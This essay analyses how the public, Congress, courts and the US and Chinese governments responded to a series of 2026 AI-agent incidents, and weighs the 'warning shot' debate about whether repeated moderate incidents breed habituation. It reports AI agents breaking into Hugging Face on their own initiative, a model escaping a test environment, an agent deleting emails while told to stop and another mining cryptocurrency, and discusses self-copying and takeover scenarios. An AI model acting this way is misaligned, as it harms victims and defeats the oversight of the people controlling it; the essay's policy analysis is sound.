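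CBS News polled Americans before and after the July break-in, but the published findings cover different subjects. In its survey of 13 to 15 May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, and a majority still expected job losses, according to CBS News (2026). In mid-September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and they wanted to slow the technology but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The July break-in should have affected the answers about harm, but there are no earlier answers to the same question to compare them with. A similar fear was already common in August 2025, when 67 per cent of those polled by Reuters and Ipsos feared consequences beyond human control, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*.

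Party affiliation may be starting to matter more. In the 2023 poll, about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said development was too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. Since President Trump opposes new regulation, some Republicans may now take the question to be about him. The polls' wording differs here too, though, and most Republicans still said development was too fast.

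The timing of the AP-NORC interviews is another reason for caution. They overlapped with the report of tens of thousands of incidents and came just after a summit where the United States and China discussed AI, so the poll may have measured concern at its peak. A second poll would be needed to show how much of that concern lasted.

### Congress, the agencies and the courts

In September, members of both parties in Congress were discussing AI safety proposals. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) tied their interest to the cyber incidents and noted that states were still writing their own rules. By October, Congress had recessed for the midterm elections without changing federal law, and none of the proposals looked likely to advance soon.

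The White House preferred voluntary measures. Major AI companies signed an accord with it in September that calls for internal and external reviews. In mid-October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the guidance is addressed to developers, but the organisations their agents broke into were not developing agents at the time. Officials had at least accepted that such incidents would recur and that companies should plan for them. This could be seen as learning or as a first step towards Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

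On 26 September Marcus complained that the administration had opened no investigation. Four days later an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the agency was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which would mean the attack did not prompt it.

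California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers dangerous. The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. No court has ruled on the case.

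Both sides in that case point to how common such incidents are, which can make the problem look either more scandalous or more ordinary. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and "the predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). One incident could have been bad luck, but 80 look like a pattern, which is close to O'Donovan's argument about repeated floods. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He treated the problem as a technical challenge for the whole industry and a poor reason to blame one firm.

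At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over its chatbots, which they say harm children, encourage paranoia and coach people to hurt themselves or others. British Columbia has sued over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the killer's violent activity on ChatGPT. These cases allege much graver harm than a break-in at a technology company, and people with no interest in computer security can easily understand them. They probably explain much of any hostility to OpenAI among state officials.

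Insurance may soften the effect of break-ins, as it did with ransomware. According to Stewarts, few insurers have so far excluded attacks by AI agents from their cyber policies, so victims could often claim much as they would after any other intrusion. The firm responsible for the agent might find it harder to insure its own liability. As long as that is true, developers have a financial reason to fear these incidents, even if victims come to treat them as routine.

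### Did the midterms turn on AI?

The elections of 3 November are a poor test of how much the incidents mattered to voters, because neither party stood to gain from them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Although 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's record on AI, they may have disapproved of his record on everything else too.

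AI was also an election issue before July. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, had raised over $100 million and backed candidates in nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Axios observed that the spending had made AI more visible to voters, which the fund's backers had not intended. Data centres, the large, power-hungry buildings that house AI systems, also featured in major races. A candidate who campaigned against a data centre might benefit from public unease about AI without mentioning Hugging Face.

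### Washington and Beijing

The international response has gone further than one might expect after incidents that did so little damage, but it falls well short of a treaty. In late September, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

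The timing suggests that the July attack helped. An incident channel is an obvious proposal two months after a startling incident, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in talks before the summit. But the two governments had other reasons to discuss AI, especially their rivalry over it and their dispute over advanced chip exports. The fact sheet's commitment to hold the "next" meeting by November also implies that such meetings were not entirely new.

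In November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed, when they met in China, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, VOA reported. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether "taking part" means approving each strike or only supervising a system that chooses its own targets. The agreement also concerns weapons, whereas the agents in the summer's incidents belonged to companies that were testing them. At most, the incidents may have made it easier for both leaders to talk about losing control.

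On the same trip, Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but said people had to watch the technology carefully. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he expects deadly military mistakes to happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The events of 2026 can't confirm that prediction, since a dialogue followed a far smaller shock and the year produced no binding commitments.

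### Did later incidents matter less?

Official responses did not shrink as the incidents increased. Most of those described here came in September or later, when the July attack was no longer new. The discussions in Congress, the accord, and the agreement with China came in September. OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The federal guidance and California's subpoena followed in October, and the lawsuit in November. The pressure on Congress that the House aide Moira Bergin described came in December, partly because of fear of AI agents.

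The accumulation of incidents could explain this sequence, but governments also take months to draft guidance or a lawsuit, so a response to July alone would have appeared in the autumn too. California's complaint is the best evidence for accumulation because it uses the later disclosures to strengthen its case about the first. The summit is weaker evidence because its date did not depend on how many agents had escaped.

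Individually, however, none of the later incidents became a national cause, as far as the responses described here show, and some produced little more than a company statement. That would count as habituation only if they had been as harmful as the first and, apart from their familiarity, as surprising. Most were smaller. Two agents that search through an office's accounts are less alarming than 700 that attack a company for two and a half days, regardless of how many similar cases people have heard of. The CIA breach was arguably as serious, but its victims were spies, the material was unclassified, and the public could blame a foreign hacker.

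Other events in the same months could explain both the strong reactions and the weak ones. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone. In late November, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded an urgent pause in advanced AI development while sharing an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about losing control of the technology. These warnings may have moved politicians more than any break-in did. But the incidents probably made the warnings more believable and may have prompted some of the developers' warnings, so the effects of the two are hard to separate even in principle.

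Concern about jobs is another possible explanation for public opinion. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told AP reporters that his main worry was losing his work to self-driving trucks, and then mentioned the film *Terminator*. For many people, fears about wages and fears about machines out of control may be a single feeling, and a question about whether AI is developing "too fast" would not distinguish between them.

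The series spans only about nineteen weeks, from 21 July to 3 December. Birkland allowed two years for an event's effects to appear, and Congress took ten months to pass even the reporting law that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack. The public and governments have had nineteen weeks to respond to the July attack but only a few days to respond to the December one. A fair comparison would measure the response to each incident over the same length of time, and for most of them that period has barely begun.

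## Would a steady stream of moderate AI incidents weaken pressure for an agreement?

Campaigners and researchers who worry about advanced AI use the term "warning shot" for an AI incident short of catastrophe that leads people to act on the larger risk. For many of them, that risk is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they want an international agreement to slow or stop its development. They disagree about whether a run of smaller failures would bring that agreement closer, and had been arguing about it for years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

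### An easily patched bug

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users. Microsoft adjusted it, and users turned the threats into jokes and songs. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern cites the episode in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* as a reason to expect no warning shots at all, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

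People call an event a "warning shot" only if nothing terrible happened, because otherwise they call it a disaster. The same event can look like a narrow escape to one observer and a minor bug that engineers have already fixed to another. Someone who promises to take the danger seriously after a warning shot has therefore promised very little, because they also decide which events count.

Early failures are also likely to look ridiculous. People see through an AI system's clumsy attempt at manipulation, and may find it as funny as a death threat from a small child. Developers patch the system, the novelty wears off, and people come to see the behaviour as ordinary. Gwern links this to normalization of deviance and adds that some people treat the Cold War's nuclear near misses as proof that the danger was small.

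The near-miss experiments support part of this argument, but only for near misses that did no visible harm, so the argument fits Sydney better than an attack with real victims. The point about definitions also proves less than Gwern claims. If people have to interpret an event before they can take it as a warning, some may find it alarming, as many did after the Hugging Face incident.

### Three incidents in three weeks

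David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the organisation Evitable, thinks that several incidents in a short time matter more than one alone. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), published four months before the Hugging Face attack, describes one incident as "a curiosity" but "three in three weeks" as "a pattern". In the three cases it lists, an AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta while she told it to stop, and a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

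In a later essay, *Warning Shots: A Theory*, Krueger answers people who expect governments to do nothing until an AI system kills a lot of people. He has watched concern grow for more than fifteen years and says it has grown very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent. If so, anything that gets their attention could help, including a mild incident, a public statement by experts or job losses from AI.

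He also thinks past disasters are the wrong comparison. Politicians could usually wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting, because their own lives weren't at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, and leaders who understood that would treat AI like a possible war. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had seen one explode.

Krueger's impression that concern is rising may be biased, because Krueger works to raise it. Polls also show a rise, but the rise was steady before 2026, so the polls don't show that particular incidents caused it. The nuclear comparison also suggests that understanding a weapon's power can lead governments to build it. When British and American leaders understood what an atomic bomb could do, they built one because they feared that Germany would do so first.

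In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that we should expect plenty of AI incidents because some real systems will be mediocre and buggy. A system that misjudges its own abilities would act too soon and fail where people could see it, unlike the nearly flawless system that writers on AI risk usually imagine, which would wait until it could win. titotal calls this speculation, and even if there are many such warnings, people could still ignore them.

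### Preparing people beforehand

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to colleagues who hope a small disaster will persuade people for them. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still interested are debating end-of-life care.

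Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew the academic debate about whether a machine could ever use language like a person, so when she saw one do it, she realised at once how much else might soon be possible. She left her job and started PauseAI US within months. ChatGPT was a warning to her mostly because of what she already understood, and she concludes that the effect of a warning shot will depend on the work campaigners have already done. She recommends teaching people a general view of the danger, because nobody can predict which incident will come.

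*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument and offers two precedents. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Then came COVID-19, which some scientists think may have started with a leak, yet that research was still largely unrestricted in August 2025. After September 11, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. An AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in several governments had prepared for the ban in advance.

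This view is close to Kingdon's idea of a policy window, and the history of aviation security and pandemic rules supports it. But it is hard to disprove, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying the public wasn't ready. A fair test would measure readiness before the incident, for example by counting the bills drafted and the people who had told pollsters they feared losing control of AI.

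### Does the harm have to grow?

In the simple accumulation model, the trend in severity mattered more than the number of events. Moderate AI incidents could stay about as severe as they are now or get worse.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the harm could stay level while the danger rises. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. AI escape attempts might become a little more competent each year and still do almost no damage until one succeeded. People who judge the risk by past harm would see no cause for alarm. Krueger's theory allows for more hope, because he thinks understanding can spread even if the incidents stay mild.

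The 2026 record is a weak test of whether moderate incidents reduce pressure for an agreement, since most of the incidents after July were smaller than the first. If the next ten incidents caused about equal harm, but hearings, news stories and concern in polls still increased from one to the next, that would be good evidence for Krueger's view. Gwern's argument would be stronger if the harm grew and the response didn't. Running the same tests on each new model would also show whether years with few incidents were safe.

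### Is each incident new in kind?

The Hugging Face attack got far more notice than several earlier incidents. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists those that most politicians missed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several intrusions, and Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum computing. Between December and February an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and took hundreds of millions of records. In April Anthropic said that a new model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. On 1 July a security firm described what it thought was the first ransomware operation to run on AI from start to finish.

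On 3 August, after the Hugging Face incident, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its data. If people had simply grown used to AI incidents, this one should have received less attention than earlier ones.

Novelty is one explanation. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the attack the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and successfully carrying out such an attack. People chose the targets in the Chinese and Mexican cases. In this attack, the model also found and used a previously unknown flaw. The ransomware operation may have been just as automated, but it was launched by a criminal, a familiar kind of attacker.

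*What Makes a Warning Shot?* puts more weight on presentation. The Hugging Face attack made a good story, like science fiction, and the companies told the public that it mattered. The April escape was reported in a 244-page document. Specialist security firms published the details of the Mexican attack, which never got the kind of prominent alert that Anthropic gave the Chinese one. The essay offers this explanation as a suspicion. The two explanations are compatible, since a company is more likely to announce something new.

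A near copy of the July attack, at a different company and equally well publicised, would help settle the matter. If it got about as much attention and led to further official action, that would favour Krueger, who expects repetition to show people a pattern. If it got little attention while a new kind of incident that did the same harm caused an outcry, people would seem to be getting used to each type in turn. That would be a milder form of habituation, because AI systems keep gaining abilities and may keep failing in new ways. But people who see a scam one month and an escaped agent the next may not realise that the two incidents have anything in common.

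### Can people see who was hurt?

In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. It was a serious attack on a power grid, yet few people outside the security industry remember it. The attack on Colonial Pipeline damaged no equipment, but Americans noticed it because they were queuing for petrol.

The Mexican case suggests that having victims isn't enough to build pressure. The stolen records included those of domestic violence victims, which is as grave as anything in the later incidents, but the harm was private and far from Washington. In Elmore's hospital example, the victims are visible, but nobody knows that an AI system killed them. An incident probably has to show people both who was hurt and what hurt them. The lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide show both, which may be why so many states have brought them.

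The Hugging Face attack counts against the view that official action requires visible victims. A technology company contained a breach, and within four months California had sued and two rival governments had announced a channel for discussing incidents. If more incidents without identifiable victims also lead to official action, smaller warnings may well be enough to build pressure for an agreement. But if an incident with named victims and an undisputed AI cause led only to condolences and an investigation, Gwern could argue that people dismiss even failures that do real harm.

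### Who says what went wrong?

After an incident, an AI company usually knows more about what happened than anyone else, and it can describe the incident as a fault it has now fixed. Microsoft could do this with Sydney, and Anthropic could point, with some justification, to its misunderstanding with a contractor.

If Anyone Builds It compares these repairs with those of other engineers. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesigned the capsule. Air-crash investigators do similar work. AI developers can't yet do this with a model, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody designs it part by part. Instead, they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. A company may be right that it has closed a hole in its testing environment, but the model may still be inclined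 to look for others.

A frightening account of an incident can also benefit the company involved. Lawfare accepts that OpenAI did not stage the Hugging Face breach but argues that the company told the story in the way that suited it best. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value and so advertises a product's power while warning about it. Investors and generals may want a model because it can break into well-defended systems.

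So companies can weaken an incident's effect by playing it down, or direct the alarm it causes towards more investment. Yet *What Makes a Warning Shot?* credits them with getting July's incidents noticed. If that is right, much depends on whether they keep disclosing incidents voluntarily once doing so leads to subpoenas. In some later cases the public learned from reporters or victims instead, which is not encouraging.

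If a fault returns after a company says it has fixed it, the response of regulators would show whether they treat incidents as cumulative evidence. If they do, they will ask why the repair failed and demand proof the next time. If they accept one patch after another, Gwern's description of them is correct. Independent investigators would make the first response more likely because they could check the company's account.

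### Do small incidents reveal the large risk?

Even if people react strongly to AI incidents, they could react to the wrong thing. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that clear disasters will probably come from fairly limited AI systems, since a superintelligence would leave no chance to recover, and that the response may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, developers could say that the danger was human misuse and that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into helping, developers could say that the chatbot was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would be safer.

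Something similar is already visible. The US guidance issued after the 2026 break-ins may prevent more of them, but it doesn't address whether companies should build more powerful models at all. A government could therefore handle every break-in well without getting any closer to an agreement about superintelligence.

The argument is strongest if the dangerous system is competent and patient, an assumption titotal doubts. A faulty system might attempt something that could only be part of a bid for control, such as copying itself to outside computers and resisting removal, long before any system could succeed. That would reveal the large risk much more clearly than a stolen database would. Krueger lists the Hugging Face attack among the milder warnings that can already partly reveal this risk, presumably because nobody had ordered the agents to attack.

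Bills and speeches are better evidence than polls of whether small incidents draw attention to the large risk. They do if lawmakers cite break-ins when proposing limits on what companies may build, but not if the incidents lead only to security standards, funding for cyber defence and rules on testing. So far most official action has been of the narrower kind. Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in November and also wanted a ban on superintelligence, but she was responding to an essay about future systems, not to a break-in.

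### Two capitals at once

A national law needs pressure in one country, but an agreement between the United States and China needs both governments to be willing at the same time, and each must expect the other to keep its word.

An incident can help bring about an agreement only if it comes when both governments are open to one. If each government were open to an agreement for three months a year, at unrelated times (these numbers are invented), both would be open at once for only about three weeks a year (¼ × ¼ × 52 ≈ 3). A severe incident that frightened both governments would make them open at the same time. Moderate incidents are more likely to matter mainly in the country where they happen, and the best-known cases of 2026 happened at American companies.

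There is less evidence of pressure in Beijing, and it would work differently there, since Chinese leaders don't face voters in November and need to be persuaded themselves. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. That statement is compatible with concern about runaway systems, but it could equally be an attempt to persuade a rival that is ahead to slow down.

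Trust is probably the harder part. Let b be how much better off a country would be if both sides kept to an agreement than if there were none, and let c be how much worse off it would be if it alone kept to it. If p is the chance that the other side complies, signing is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (b + c)

With b at 2 and c at 8, a leader needs to be more than 80 per cent confident in the other side. An alarming incident raises b, because it makes the danger that both would avoid look worse. If b doubles to 4, the leader needs only about 67 per cent. But an incident that shows AI's dangers usually also shows its power, which makes being the only country without it look worse too. If c also doubles, to 16, the leader again needs to be more than 80 per cent confident.

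Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued along these lines the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*, he told CNBC that AI attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That claim is hard to square with the summer's incidents, several of which involved OpenAI and Anthropic models, but it shows how an official can treat incidents as a reason to race. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 is a precedent, because it alarmed Americans and led Congress to spend far more on science and education.

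In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. But Frudd reports that after Shenzhen he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Krueger expects leaders to fear for their lives, and a leader who did would presumably not set that limit.

Krueger's own example shows that governments can agree on a danger without agreeing on a remedy. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control and said it would give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Both governments said they favoured disarmament, but neither trusted the other to follow through, and they reached no agreement.

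Compliance would be hard to check for AI as well. The understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions has no published monitoring method, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, and the governments haven't said which operations count as major. An outsider also can't see whether an officer or a program chose a target.

If incidents are building pressure for an agreement, both governments will probably start discussing inspections, because a government seriously considering limits needs a way to check that the other side is complying. Further export restrictions and bigger budgets for national laboratories after each incident would suggest that the incidents are intensifying the rivalry instead.

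### Is quiet cooperation a better fit?

American and Soviet warships harassed each other at sea for much of the 1960s. In May 1967 a US destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. None of the many incidents came close to starting a war, but both navies stood to lose ships and sailors. Washington proposed talks in 1968, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near one another but did not limit the size of either fleet. It also provided for regular meetings between the navies, which continued even when relations were poor in the early 1980s.

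This is probably the most useful precedent for a stream of moderate AI incidents. The agreement dealt with a nuisance for both sides, and neither gave up an advantage by signing it. Compliance was also easy to check, since a captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance.

The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing followed a similar pattern. Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The summit later that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By November the two sides were also planning to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, though Bessent warned in a speech that they should "harbor no illusions" about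 their differences (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

None of this requires either country to slow down. It may also need less alarm than a treaty would, because officials can exchange testing methods without winning a vote. Steady incidents could help by giving both sides something specific to discuss and a reason to keep their communication line working, though a frightening one might pressure leaders to blame each other in public.

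Even quiet cooperation has been slow. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the notification system was still not operating in mid-November and that the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials. That week the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration to protect the supply of AI technology from theft and smuggling, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive groupings. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, officials may struggle to decide which incidents justify a call.

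Cooperation of this kind could lead to a treaty or take the place of one. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Protests against radioactive fallout had been growing for years, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also brought both countries close to war. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The naval agreement followed a run of moderate incidents and didn't grow into a broader treaty.

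The first serious use of the AI channel will help show whether it could lead to a treaty. If one government reports an incident that embarrasses its own companies, the other has some reason to trust it with more, and the talks could move on to limits. But the steady stream of incidents will have produced little more than a way of managing them if each government reports only the attacks it blames on the other, or if leaders cite the channel as a reason to reject every proposed treaty.

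## What could stop repeated AI incidents from being treated as normal?

A channel between Washington and Beijing would carry news of AI incidents, but neither government would have to act on it. Some other fields have found ways to keep responding to a recurring harm after most people have lost interest. Whether their methods would work for AI depends largely on who learns of an incident and who then has to respond.

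### Investigating every crash

An international convention requires countries to investigate airliner crashes on their territory. The investigators aim only to prevent another crash and leave blame to others. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, independently of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board can't make rules, but it publishes what went wrong and recommends changes, and the transportation secretary must reply within 90 days. By the board's own count, more than four in five of its recommendations lead to action.

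This process can work without public alarm. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the board recommended ways to make the vapour in fuel tanks less likely to ignite. Airlines objected to the cost, and the public moved on. The board kept the recommendation open and put it on its list of most wanted changes. The FAA issued a rule in 2008, twelve years after the explosion. That was slow, but the issue would probably have been dropped if it had depended on news coverage.

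Aviation also collects reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly cleared the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a system that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially. It receives about 100,000 reports each year. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days.

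From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of a large American passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, simulators and warning systems contributed to this, so it is unclear how much investigation did. The period ended when an army helicopter hit a passenger jet near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other near that airport. The FAA had the data and had not acted on it, which looks very much like Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Near-miss reports help only if someone is required to study them and respond.

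Anyone investigating an AI incident would need the log of what the agents did, which the developer holds. AI companies now largely investigate themselves, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The bill, from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a five-member board that could subpoena evidence. The board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, have proposed an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board that would open a case only when an incident met clear criteria, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

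Markey's board would resemble the NTSB, whose recommendations are influential partly because the FAA can require every airline to follow them. No federal agency has that power over AI developers, so companies could ignore the board's advice.

### Organising the victims

In 1980 a drunk driver killed Cari Lightner, a 13-year-old girl walking near her home in California. He had earlier drunk-driving convictions. Her mother, Candace Lightner, founded the group that became Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD).

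Drunk driving then killed nearly 60 Americans a day, mostly one or two at a time, so no single crash could become a focusing event. MADD showed the public the names, photographs and grieving parents behind deaths that had been treated as statistics. Its members watched judges sentence drunk drivers and testified to legislators. New deaths also brought new members, so the organisation grew stronger as the crashes continued. In the simple accumulation model, this corresponds to a threshold for change that falls with each event.

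In 1984 Congress voted to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. President Reagan signed the law, although he had at first opposed it as interference with the states. In 2000, long after the campaign against drunk driving was no longer new, Congress used the same threat to establish a national blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent.

The number of deaths suggests that the campaign mattered. Federal figures show that deaths involving a driver over that limit fell from about 21,000 of 44,000 road deaths in 1982 to about 9,900 of 32,500 in 2011. Deaths in other crashes stayed close to 23,000, so safer cars alone can't explain the fall. An ageing population and changing drinking habits probably helped, and researchers can't easily separate MADD's influence from the shift in attitudes that made people join it. Drunk-driving deaths had risen again to about 12,400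 by 2023.

AI break-ins have not produced victims of this kind, because the victims are mostly companies with lawyers and insurers. The harm that chatbots do to children comes much closer to producing them. Parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides have testified before Congress, and campaign groups have pressed states for new laws. In October 2026 New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features from companion chatbots for children, according to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). California had passed related laws a month earlier.

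A victims' organisation tends to fight the kind of harm its members suffered. Parents who want safer chatbots may have no view on whether companies should build superintelligence. PauseAI US has the broader aim, but its members are mostly worried about a future loss, and it isn't clear whether worry can sustain an organisation for decades as bereavement has sustained MADD.

### Making gradual change look sudden

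Rising temperatures are easy to overlook because each winter resembles the last. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether people would take the trend more seriously if it were presented as a series of yes-or-no facts.

In one experiment, 799 Americans read about a fictional town, Townsville, where people skate on a lake in winter. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs, so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. This group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had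 not seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports the main difference as 0.40 standard deviations, a modest effect.

Adding a trend line to the temperature graph didn't remove the difference, so people weren't simply failing to notice the warming. In a second experiment, 398 people judged whether the data contained a sudden change. There was none, but 73 per cent of those shown the lake graph thought there was, compared with 56 per cent of those shown temperatures. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the effects of climate change higher.

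Liu and colleagues explain the illusion with a model of an ideal observer who looks for a break in the data:

P(break in year i | data) ∝ P(data | break in year i) × P(break in year i)

The left side is how likely it is that the break came in year i, given the data. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how well the data fit a break in that year, with one pattern before it and another after it. The second is how likely a break in that year seemed before seeing the data, which the model sets equal for every year. Temperatures vary so much from winter to winter that a gradual rise is hard to see. Yes-or-no data don't show that variation, so a run of frozen winters followed by a run of thawed ones looks like a switch. Both the model and people identified particular years more firmly for lakes than for temperatures. But the model assumes that a break happened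 and estimates only the year, so it can't explain why some people saw a break and others didn't.

The result held for five real lakes, with average ratings of 7.76 and 6.71. Part of the effect may be emotional, since losing a skating season means more to people than a rise of a degree or two. Replacing the labels on the yes-or-no graphs with the duller "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" weakened the effect where the trend was faint but made little difference where it was clear.

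These experiments bear only indirectly on habituation. Each participant looked at a graph once, in a study that took about two minutes, whereas people get used to worsening conditions over years. The researchers say they have yet to test whether such graphs slow that adjustment or lead anyone to act. It is also awkward to persuade people with a break that isn't there, even if every data point is true.

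For AI, a yes-or-no question might be whether an AI agent acted on an outside system without permission in a given month. The answer would have been yes in every month from May to August 2026, counting only cases now public. A graph of the answers would show readers that something had changed. But once the answer is always yes, the graph stops showing anything new, as with a lake that no longer freezes, and campaigners would need a question whose answer could still be no.

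### Agreeing on the response beforehand

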